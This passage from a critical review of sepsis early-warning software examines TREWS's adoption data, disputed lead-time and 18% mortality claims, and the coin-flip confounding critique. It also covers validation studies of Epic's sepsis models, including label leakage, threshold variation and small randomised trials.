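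The researchers used the same 3,775 patients to examine what made a clinician more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours. To study dismissals, they used a more strictly defined group of 2,463 patients whose alerts were evaluated promptly and who received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died, entered hospice care or were transferred to another hospital. The long treatment makes it more likely that these patients had sepsis. Clinicians confirmed 1,751 of the alerts and dismissed 712, or 29%.

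The percentages below are adjusted for the other factors. "No clear difference" means that the result is compatible with no effect.

| Factor | Alert evaluated within three hours | True case dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician worked in the emergency department | 22% more likely | 53% less likely |
| Clinician had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 22% more likely | 34% less likely |
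| Patient was over 70 | 6% more likely | 31% less likely |
| Patient was more severely ill than most | No clear difference | 46% more likely |
| Patient lacked typical signs of sepsis | No clear difference | 28% more likely |
| Alert came between 7 am and 3 pm | 3% more likely | No clear difference |
| Alert came between 3 pm and 11 pm | No clear difference | 20% more likely |
| Alert came between 11 pm and 7 am | No clear difference | 19% more likely |
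| Unit had many alerts in the past day | 6% less likely | No clear difference |

Whether an alert got a prompt answer depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Emergency staff use the electronic record more constantly, follow stricter sepsis protocols and saw most of the first alerts. The effect of recent experience with TREWS is harder to interpret. Using the system may have taught clinicians to trust it, but those who had used it recently may also have liked it from the start. If practice does build trust, training with simulated alerts could help on the wards, where clinicians saw few real ones.

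The patient's condition had more influence on dismissals. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who lacked typical signs of sepsis, which the researchers defined as having no more than one abnormal result among lactate, white blood cell count and temperature. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts for the sickest patients, whose other illnesses can hide sepsis or explain the same measurements. This is understandable, but it weakens the case for the tool, because an alert helps most when the doctor would otherwise have missed the diagnosis, and clinicians were more likely to reject correct alerts in the cases where that could happen.

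Staff dismissed more alerts for true sepsis cases in the evening and at night. Henry and colleagues suggest workload may be the reason, since emergency departments fill up through the day and dismissing an alert may seem faster than confirming it and completing the documentation. They propose extra support for staff in the busiest hours.

### What clinicians said about TREWS

The group could not tell from click counts why clinicians trusted the system, so it also interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at the first hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months. They worked in the emergency department and intensive care, and some of the physicians worked on general wards. The interviewers asked how TREWS had affected their work and what concerned them about it, and three researchers sorted the answers into themes. Henry and colleagues stopped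 recruiting when new interviews no longer produced new ideas.

Everyone preferred TREWS to the old alert. One physician had found that alert "irritating" because it prompted doctors to order another lactate test each time they opened the chart, even after they had ruled out sepsis. Clinicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" that could alert them to a change in a patient while they were busy elsewhere. In the emergency department, it helped them decide whom to see next. They did not think it swayed their diagnosis, and when they disagreed with an alert, they relied on their own judgement.

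Few of the clinicians understood how TREWS worked. Most thought it was better than the old alert simply because it considered more measurements, and some believed that it checked each value against a fixed limit, as the old alert did. They still trusted TREWS because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, because a colleague or department head had recommended it, or because they had read about how the developers tested it. They also valued being able to question the developers directly. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own.

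These answers conflict with a popular explanation for the high response rate. Kathleen Blake, a senior adviser at the American Medical Association, told Smith that the researchers attributed it to telling users which factors had triggered an alert. But the interviewed clinicians seldom had time for the list of influential measurements, and said that knowing how the model reached its result in a particular case would not change their decision. Saria told MedTech Dive that accuracy was critical to whether clinicians would adopt the tool. The interviews fit this explanation better, since the clinicians' main complaint about the old alert was that it was so often wrong.

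The clinicians worried mostly about what might happen if such systems spread. Several feared that colleagues would stop examining patients properly and rely on a tool to decide what to do, and one said they had already seen this happen. Others thought that regulators might use the alerts to impose standard treatment even when the doctor disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment. An emergency physician pointed out that the software "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning everything a doctor notices at the bedside. When asked what would persuade them to treat a patient before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned evidence from clinical trials, or dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

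The interview sample was small and came from one hospital, and the people who agreed to take part may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues. The interviewers knew the system, and several of the researchers had helped build it, which may have discouraged criticism. However, the response rates from all five hospitals suggest that the interviewees' willingness to use TREWS was not unusual.

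### Hours earlier than what?

Saria told MedTech Dive that the failure to measure lead time and accuracy rigorously had been "a huge flaw in the field". The best-known claims about TREWS's own lead time are also unclear.

Bayesian Health announced a lead time of "5.7 hours earlier" when the papers appeared in July 2022, and repeated it when the FDA cleared the device in 2026. The company did not state in either announcement what TREWS was earlier than. The figures it listed beside the lead time come from the 2021 preprint on adoption, which does not contain the 5.7-hour figure.

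Johns Hopkins Medicine reported that TREWS detected "the most severe sepsis cases" an average of nearly six hours earlier than traditional methods. If this is the same result that Bayesian Health reported, rounded up, then it applies only to the sickest patients, and Bayesian Health left out that restriction. Johns Hopkins did not explain whether "traditional methods" meant a doctor's first suspicion, an older alert or the start of treatment. *Here's how AI is helping doctors identify and treat sepsis hours earlier* (World Economic Forum, 2022) gives the same account and adds that the system also reviewed 173,931 previous cases. Those cases could have supplied the comparison, but the article does not connect them with the six-hour figure.

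The missing reference point matters because some ways of measuring lead time make it look longer when doctors respond slowly. For example, if lead time were measured from the alert to the first antibiotic order in patients monitored by TREWS, it would be six hours if every doctor ignored the alert for six hours, even though the patients would be worse off. A comparison with similar patients at hospitals without TREWS would avoid this problem. The 1.85-hour result compares groups of patients after their alerts, so it does not measure how far ahead of doctors the alerts came.

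An even larger figure, 48 hours, circulated after the clearance. Healthcare Dive attributed to the company a claim that the system can detect sepsis nearly two to 48 hours faster than traditional methods. CIDRAP reported that it flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. A clinician's suspicion is at least a recognisable point to measure from, but the maximum could come from a single unusual case and is a poor guide to the usual patient.

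The 48-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with a device meant to predict sepsis no more than 24 hours ahead. A correct flag could come 48 hours before a clinician's suspicion only if the patient had sepsis for at least a day before anyone suspected it. If the average lead was about six hours even in the most severe cases, most warnings probably came much nearer the lower end of the range.

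## The 2022 study behind the claim of nearly 20% fewer deaths

The claim that TREWS cuts deaths by nearly 20% comes from *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*. Adams, Henry and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in July 2022, alongside the study of how clinicians used the system. They examined patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time, with a relative reduction of about 18% after adjustment for other differences between the groups.

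Every patient in this comparison had a TREWS alert. The researchers compared two responses to the alert and had no group of patients treated without TREWS. The 18% reduction in deaths would be the effect of the software only if prompt confirmation itself saved lives and if the promptly confirmed patients would have fared as badly as the others without TREWS.

### From 590,736 encounters to 6,877 patients

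TREWS monitored 590,736 encounters, and the researchers afterwards identified sepsis in 13,680 of them (2.3%). They then limited the analysis to patients whom an alert might have helped, meaning those who received their first antibiotic within 24 hours after an alert. This excluded patients whom TREWS never flagged, patients whom doctors were already treating, and patients who received antibiotics very late or not at all. It left 6,877 patients, about half of those with sepsis.

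The 24-hour condition could bias the result in either direction. It excludes anyone who died untreated after staff ignored an alert, which would hide some of the harm of not responding. But it also excludes mildly ill patients who did well without prompt antibiotics. Doctors probably confirmed few of those patients' alerts, so excluding them makes the comparison group look sicker.

Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of the 6,877 patients (61%). The other 2,657 make up the comparison group. For these patients, clinicians confirmed the alert later, dismissed it, or never evaluated it.

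Press coverage made the study sound like a much larger experiment. Scientific American called it a trial and described more than 760,000 encounters, including more than 17,000 patients who developed sepsis. The mortality result is based on 6,877 patients, who were grouped according to their doctors' decisions rather than assigned to a group.

### The difference in deaths

In the promptly confirmed group, 14.6% of patients died in hospital, compared with 19.2% in the comparison group, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. The two groups were not equally ill to begin with, so the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure.

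An invented example shows what adjustment does. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and 10% of mildly ill patients and 30% of severely ill patients die whatever the doctor does with the alert. If 200 patients in the confirmed group and 400 in the comparison group are severely ill, 140 patients die in the first group and 180 in the second. Confirming the alert appears to save 40 lives, although it has no effect. Adjusting for severity removes the difference by comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe cases with severe cases.

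The TREWS researchers used a statistical model to adjust for many characteristics at once, including age and other demographic details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and measures of severity. The adjusted difference in death rates was 3.34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), so the measured characteristics accounted for about a quarter of the original gap.

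The relative figure is this difference divided by the death rate expected without prompt confirmation. The results table for the main analysis gives a relative reduction of 18.18%, which implies that the death rate fell from about 18.4% to 15.0%. The paper's abstract gives 18.7%, with an interval of 9.4% to 27.0%. Bayesian Health's 18% matches the table, while *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, repeats the abstract's figure. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the width of the interval, which is compatible with a reduction of about half the headline figure or about one and a half times it.

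The death count includes only patients who died in hospital. A patient who left for hospice care and died there a few days later would not be included, so the comparison could be misleading if patients in one group went to hospice more often than those in the other.

Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed also had less organ failure and shorter stays. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) recalculated these results with further adjustment in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, a reply to critics published two months after the study. In the 72 hours after the alert, SOFA scores, which measure organ failure, rose by 0.22 points less in the promptly confirmed group (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.38). This is a small average difference on a 24-point scale, equivalent to about one patient in five scoring one point lower. The median stay was 9.1 hours shorter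 (2.6 to 15.6). The original estimates for both outcomes were slightly larger.

Neither result covers every patient. The SOFA analysis left out patients who, within the 72 hours, went to hospice, moved to another acute hospital or left against medical advice. The researchers calculated length of stay only for survivors. If prompt treatment saved some very ill patients, they probably had long stays, so the calculation would understate how much prompt treatment shortened other patients' stays.

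Among patients whom TREWS marked as especially high risk when it raised the alert, the adjusted difference in death rates was 4.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 8.3. The researchers concluded that hospitals could use this mark to find the patients who would benefit most from early treatment. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the 3.34-point difference found for all patients is well within the interval. Even if the relative benefit were the same for everyone, the absolute difference would also be larger in a group where more patients die.

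### Why the study compared responses to alerts

Earlier sepsis studies often measured treatment delay from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. Adams and colleagues argue that arrival is not an "actionable 'time zero'", because there may be no reason yet to suspect sepsis. If a patient deteriorates six hours after arrival and receives antibiotics an hour later, the treatment was quick, but measuring from arrival would give a delay of seven hours.

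The alert is a fairer starting point. When it appears, every patient has crossed the hospital's threshold and has a sign of organ dysfunction in the record, so a clinician has something to act on. Both groups also come from the same hospitals over the same years, which avoids a common problem with comparing deaths before and after a launch. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that such a comparison cannot separate an algorithm's effect from existing trends and other efforts to improve care.

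The five hospitals launched TREWS over 13 months, so for part of that time only some of them had it. Researchers could instead have compared changes in deaths at hospitals that had just started using it with changes at hospitals that had not. If the launch order had been random, this would have been a kind of randomised trial. Five hospitals might have been too few for a precise answer, but the study would at least have compared having the software with not having it.

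The researchers concluded that large randomised trials were needed to confirm their findings. They described an association between prompt confirmation of alerts and survival, which they presented as a sign of what early warning systems might achieve. The claim that the system "cuts deaths by nearly 20%" omits both qualifications.

### A coin flip that seemed to save lives

Within weeks of publication, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), at the University of California San Diego and Emory University, argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* that the result was probably "severely biased". Their main objection was that a doctor who already suspects sepsis will tend both to confirm an alert and to treat the patient quickly, so prompt confirmation and survival would be associated even if the alert changed nothing. The same objection applies to the study of treatment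 times.

Causal researchers call a link between two things that runs through a shared cause a back-door path. To close this one, an analysis has to compare patients whose doctors were equally far along when the alert appeared. Nemati and colleagues suspected that the problem was especially serious for TREWS because its designers held back alerts until a sign of organ dysfunction appeared in the record, and by then doctors might well have seen the same sign.

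To show how large the bias could be, they invented a useless alert and added it to old records of more than 660,000 emergency visits from the health systems of UC San Diego and Grady Hospital in Atlanta. For each patient, a computer flipped a fair coin repeatedly, starting at the first assessment, and placed the alert at the first head. They then checked for a lactate result above 1 mmol/L, a fairly low threshold. They randomly assigned 60% of the patients who already had such a result at the time of the alert to the "study" group. Everyone else, including all patients without a lactate result, went into the control group.

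Nemati and colleagues kept only patients with sepsis whose first antibiotic came within 24 hours after the imaginary alert, as in the TREWS study. The groups then looked like this:

| | San Diego: study group | San Diego: control group | Atlanta: study group | Atlanta: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
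| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Highest SOFA score in 72 hours | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Length of stay | 96 hours | 144 hours | 118 hours | 123 hours |

The coin-flip alert did not exist when doctors were treating these patients, so it could not have saved anyone. Yet its study group had faster treatment, fewer deaths and less organ failure than the control group. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level, SIRS criteria and SOFA score, the odds of death in the control group were still 2.2 times as high as in the study group in San Diego and 1.6 times as high in Atlanta. The difference disappeared only when they also adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all.

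This happened because the sorting rule had selected patients whose care was already under way. A patient who has a lactate result at a random moment has usually seen a clinician who thought the test worthwhile, while a patient without one may still be waiting or may have symptoms that have not made anyone think of sepsis. A severity score does not capture this difference.

The experiment shows that this kind of study can produce an apparent benefit when none exists. It does not measure how much of the TREWS result arose that way, because Nemati and colleagues chose their own sorting rule and made it extreme. Every patient in their study group had a lactate result. Their patients were also much less ill than those in the TREWS study, where 15% to 19% died.

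### What doctors had ordered before the alert

Adams and colleagues replied that clinicians would ignore an alert that fired at random, and would not use it to document suspected sepsis in the way the experiment assumed. In their view, the coin-flip result only repeated the well-known finding that patients do better when doctors recognise sepsis early. This does not quite answer the objection from Nemati and colleagues, which depends only on the possibility that confirmation reflects what the doctor already thinks, and not on anyone obeying a random alert.

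The more useful part of the reply was new data on whether clinicians had ordered a lactate test, blood cultures or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert, which the Johns Hopkins researchers checked for all 6,877 patients. These orders are early steps in sepsis care, so they give some indication of what doctors suspected. The last column below combines the two groups.

| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours | All patients |
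|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% | 70% |
| Blood cultures | 70.1% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% | 53% |

As the critics had predicted, clinicians were already further along in caring for the patients whose alerts they later confirmed. The gap was widest for blood cultures, the order that most directly signals a suspected infection. The lactate gap was nine points, far smaller than in the coin-flip experiment.

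The researchers then repeated the main analysis with these orders and their timing included. They also added the time of day, the number of patients arriving on the unit and the number of recent alerts, in case busy staff were both slower to respond and slower to treat. The estimates now stand as follows:

| Analysis | Difference in deaths, percentage points (95% interval) | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
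|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 4.6 | 24% |
| Main analysis, as published | 3.34 (1.7 to 5.1) | 18.18% (abstract: 18.7%, 9.4 to 27.0) |
| With earlier orders, time of day and workload added | 2.73 (1.06 to 4.52) | 15.18% (6.26 to 23.73) |

Adams and colleagues concluded that the extra variables had not substantively changed their findings, and noted that the old and new confidence intervals for deaths overlapped by about 82%. The overlap is weak evidence because both analyses used the same patients, so the intervals would overlap heavily anyway. It matters more that adjusting for earlier orders removed less than a fifth of the difference in deaths. The adjustment should have removed most of it if the TREWS result had been purely the kind of illusion that the critics created.

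The 15% figure is a better estimate than 18%. Doctors placed these orders before the alert, so the alert cannot have caused them, and there is no good reason to leave them out. Bayesian Health still used 18% when it announced the clearance in 2026.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor's level of suspicion "cannot be directly measured", so even the new analysis can only approximate it. One doctor may order cultures because the emergency department does so for every patient with a fever, and another because the patient looks septic. The orders look the same in the record, but the second doctor is more likely to confirm the alert and act quickly.

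The table also bears on the claim that TREWS detects sepsis hours earlier than doctors do. Clinicians had ordered blood cultures before the alert for 63% of the patients, on average between one and two hours earlier. All these patients then received antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. Under the Sepsis-3 rule for dating a suspected infection, doctors had therefore suspected one before the alert in almost two-thirds of cases. An infection is not yet sepsis, and some of these doctors may still have learned from the alert how serious the illness was. But the study left out patients who had started antibiotics before the alert, so across all sepsis cases, doctors probably suspected an infection before TREWS did more often than this.

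### Patients whose alerts nobody confirmed

The groups may also have differed in ways other than suspicion before the alert. Patients were in the comparison group for various reasons, some of which could affect survival whether or not the alert did.

In the study of adoption at the same hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct alerts for the most severely ill patients and for those without typical signs of sepsis. These dismissals would have added complicated cases to the comparison group. An 85-year-old with heart failure, kidney disease and a slowly developing infection, for example, is hard to diagnose and to save. The model adjusted for recorded illnesses and severity, but a list of diagnoses does not fully describe how frail a patient is. Nemati and colleagues raised frailty as a possible confounder, and the variables added in the reply do not include it.

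Late confirmations present a different problem. A doctor may see an alert at 2 pm, reasonably decide to wait, and confirm it at 8 pm because the patient's blood pressure has fallen. This patient counts towards the comparison group and has a high risk of dying. The late confirmation was a response to the deterioration and did not cause it, but the analysis cannot separate this case from one in which a doctor overlooked the alert for six hours.

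The three-hour limit is also somewhat arbitrary. If one doctor confirmed an alert after two hours and 55 minutes and another took ten minutes longer, their patients fall into different groups, though their care may have been identical. Patients who died within the first three hours, before anyone confirmed the alert, would also be counted as deaths in the comparison group. This should have little effect on the result, because the period is short and patients had to receive antibiotics to enter the analysis.

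Some biases make TREWS look less effective. As in the adoption study, the comparison group may include patients whom doctors treated promptly without opening the TREWS page. The promptly confirmed patients were also more likely to have a lactate level above 2 mmol/L (75%, compared with 61% of the others), and high lactate usually means a higher risk of death.

A hidden difference between the groups would have to be large to explain the whole 18% reduction in deaths, but a smaller one could explain much of it. For example, some patients might be "hard cases" in a way the records do not show, and twice as likely to die as others with the same measurements. If hard cases made up 20% of the confirmed group, they would have to make up about 47% of the comparison group to explain the whole reduction. That is a large imbalance to remain after so much adjustment. If they made up 30% of the confirmed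 group and 49% of the comparison group, the same imbalance as for patients without an earlier blood culture order, the true reduction would be about 6%.

These percentages are invented, but they suggest that confounding could more easily account for much of the result than for all of it.

### Could faster treatment save that many lives?

Another test of the causal reading is whether the known effects of prompt treatment are large enough to explain the difference in deaths. In the adoption study, patients with a prompt confirmation had an antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others. In a study of New York hospitals, Seymour and colleagues found that each hour of delay was associated with 4% higher odds of death.

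Together, these two figures imply a modest benefit. At a death rate of 18.4%, giving antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner would lower the rate to about 17.3%. That drop of 1.1 percentage points is a third of the 3.34 points reported in the TREWS study. Comparing patients whose alerts clinicians evaluated promptly with those whose alerts they did not gives a more cautious estimate of 1.12 hours, which would lower the death rate by less than 0.7 points. At the New York rate, patients would have to receive antibiotics about six hours sooner for antibiotics alone to account for the whole reported difference.

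The rest of the benefit could have come from other care, since a doctor who confirms sepsis may also give fluids, watch the patient more closely or call intensive care. The median also doesn't reflect the patients who would have waited much longer than average, and they may have gained the most. Still, the benefit is three times as large as expected from faster antibiotics alone, which is a reason to suspect that part of it is due to confounding.

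The New York rate is uncertain. *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, an analysis of 104,248 adults with suspected infection at five hospitals, examines how researchers' choices affect such estimates. Many earlier studies adjusted for few characteristics and included patients with very long delays. They also combined sepsis with septic shock and assumed that every hour of delay does equal harm, as the calculation above does. If delay matters less for patients without shock, as other research suggests, faster antibiotics would explain even less of the TREWS result.

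Research on other systems gives little reason to expect a large effect on deaths. *Patient Safety Practices Focused on Sepsis Prediction and Recognition*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covered studies of hospital programmes for predicting or recognising sepsis published from 2018 to August 2023. It found no demonstrated effect on adult deaths compared with usual care. The reviewers rated the strength of this evidence as low for both emergency departments and whole hospitals, so they did not rule out a benefit. AHRQ's previous review was more favourable to automated alerts, finding moderate evidence of better outcomes despite inconsistent results. TREWS may be better than earlier systems, and its response rates were higher. But since most similar programmes show no clear effect, an 18% reduction in deaths needs stronger evidence than one non-randomised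 comparison.

### Who had a financial interest

Henry and Saria had financial ties to Bayesian Health and, like Johns Hopkins, stood to gain from a favourable result. Saria listed the company among her affiliations in the September 2022 reply.

The critics, Nemati and Shashikumar, also had competing interests. They had co-founded Healcisio, a UC San Diego startup that develops sepsis-prediction software, and were its scientific advisers. As a competitor, Healcisio could benefit from doubts about TREWS. Nemati had a grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which had helped to fund TREWS.

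Both sides disclosed these interests, which make independent analysis more valuable but do not settle who was right. The 2022 exchange included no such analysis. Nemati and colleagues tested their argument on other hospitals' records, while the Johns Hopkins team reanalysed the TREWS patients itself. To its credit, the team published figures on earlier orders that partly supported its critics.

### How many deaths would that be?

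The 18% figure applies only to patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, so even if prompt confirmation caused the entire difference, TREWS would not have cut sepsis deaths across the five hospitals by 18%. In that case, the difference of 3.34 percentage points among the 4,220 patients in that group would mean about 141 fewer deaths.

The paper's table of patient characteristics divides 12,341 sepsis encounters into the two groups that the researchers compared and a third that they left out. Across all three groups, 1,836 patients died. Adding the 141 averted deaths gives 1,977, so the overall reduction in deaths would be about 7%. Based on the confidence interval for the main analysis, the range is about 4% to 10%. With the reply's estimate of 2.73 percentage points, the number of averted deaths falls to 115 and the reduction to about 6%.

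The third group was the 5,464 sepsis patients whom TREWS had not flagged. About 13% of them died, a lower rate than in either of the other groups. Nemati and colleagues suggested that these patients might serve as an alternative control group, and noted that they died less often than the promptly confirmed patients. This would be a poor comparison. A system that relies on signs of organ failure will tend to miss milder cases, so the unflagged patients were probably less ill from the start. Their lower death rate is not evidence that alerts do harm, but it shows how much the apparent effect of TREWS depends on the comparison group.

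The estimate of 141 is probably also too high as a count of lives saved by the software. It assumes that without TREWS, all 4,220 patients would have received the same kind of care as the comparison group. But doctors had already ordered blood cultures for 70% of them before any alert appeared. Many of those doctors would presumably have diagnosed and treated sepsis without an alert, perhaps just as quickly.

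## How other sepsis alerts performed, 2017 to 2026

When the TREWS results appeared in July 2022, hundreds of US hospitals were already using another alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems had released in 2018. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's EHR software. Hospitals often switch on such tools without first testing them on their own patients. Outside researchers' tests of the Epic model gave hospitals good reason to distrust sepsis alerts in general.

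### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known test of Epic's sepsis model came from the University of Michigan, where Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) recount in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five. Staff who checked each patient only once, at the first alert, would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis.

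Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and could not learn from the cases they missed. The two groups had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

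The model was also less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to an analysis of more than 800,000 encounters described in Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston. Over the whole hospital stay, the alert appeared in 41% of sepsis cases (sensitivity), and 31% of flagged encounters involved sepsis (positive predictive value). When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, sensitivity was 15% and positive predictive value was 8%. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

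### How a model learns from doctors' orders

Unlike TREWS, the original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise a patient's score. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics at 9.15 am. The orders raise the patient's risk score above the alert threshold at 9.30, and at 11 am the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A conventional evaluation would count the alert as a correct warning 90 minutes early, although the doctor had acted before it appeared.

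Researchers call this label leakage because the model's input data contains information about the outcome it is meant to predict. The original Epic model was especially prone to it because its training data also used clinicians' actions to mark when sepsis began.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs.

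| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay, even after sepsis had begun | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model could not pick out patients with sepsis before doctors began to act. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Accuracy fell furthest when the cut-off was the blood culture order.

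Leakage explains only part of the fall, because the task is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information of any kind. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop might have occurred even without leakage.

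Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally". *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also reported Epic's reply that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had found that it helped patients. The model could help even if Wiens is right, because an alert that reflects one clinician's concern may prompt another to act, such as a nurse who doesn't know what the doctor suspects. But the alert would then be passing on a suspicion, and hospitals bought the model to detect sepsis that nobody had suspected.

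TREWS is less vulnerable to leakage, but its published sensitivity also includes flags raised at any point in the hospital stay, as in the first row of the table above.

### Epic's rebuilt version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

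The largest evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. With the threshold set to find 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the original. The new version is clearly better, but roughly three-quarters or more of the patients it flags at that threshold still do not have sepsis.

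It also depended less on what doctors had already done. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The model's median lead over doctors, counting only the cases it caught first, ranged from 1.4 hours at one health system to 7.1 hours at another.

The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Some of those patients were presumably very ill on arrival.

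Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England. They ran it silently, so the alerts could not influence care or the later classification of patients. They measured its performance against three definitions of sepsis, using a threshold for each that balanced missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition of sepsis | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Median lead time |
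|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1, Medicare's measure | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, from the CDC | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row covers the same software, hospitals and months, but the highest PPV is nearly twice the lowest, and the longest lead time is more than three times the shortest. SEP-1 has the highest AUC but a low PPV, because few patients meet that definition. For Sepsis-3, the chosen threshold gave a sensitivity of 82% and flagged 21% of all encounters.

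Dutta and colleagues concluded that the new version did not lose significant accuracy when they used only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. This holds for scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, where the AUC barely changed. But for scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell substantially, from 0.89 to 0.75, though this is still far higher than the original model's AUC at Michigan.

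The measured accuracy of Epic's model depends heavily on whether researchers judge whole hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, using the version that Epic supplies without local retraining. When they judged each stay by its highest score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alarms for each true one. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one, when they judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

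The second method is closer to the experience of nurses and doctors, who must decide what to do about each alert when it appears. It also let the researchers test a common remedy for alarm fatigue, silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing, but at Tufts it lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm in a patient who later developed sepsis suppressed a later, useful alert.

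None of these studies measured whether the new version prevents deaths.

### What the randomised trials found

A randomised trial assigns the alert to patients or hospital units by chance, so doctors' suspicions cannot determine who is in which group. This avoids the main weakness of the TREWS mortality study. Few sepsis alerts have been tested this way, and most of the trials were too small to show much about the effect on deaths.

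Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of a machine-learning sepsis alert on 142 intensive-care patients. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, a review, reports that 8.96% of the 67 patients in the alert group died in hospital, compared with 21.3% of the 75 in the control group. The average stay was 10.3 days with the alert and 13 days without it.

Those percentages correspond to six deaths in the alert group and 16 in the control group. A simple calculation from these counts gives a difference of about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 24. An alert that more than halved deaths would be one of the most effective measures in intensive care, so chance probably contributed to the result. If three more patients in the alert group had died, the trial would not have shown a clear difference.

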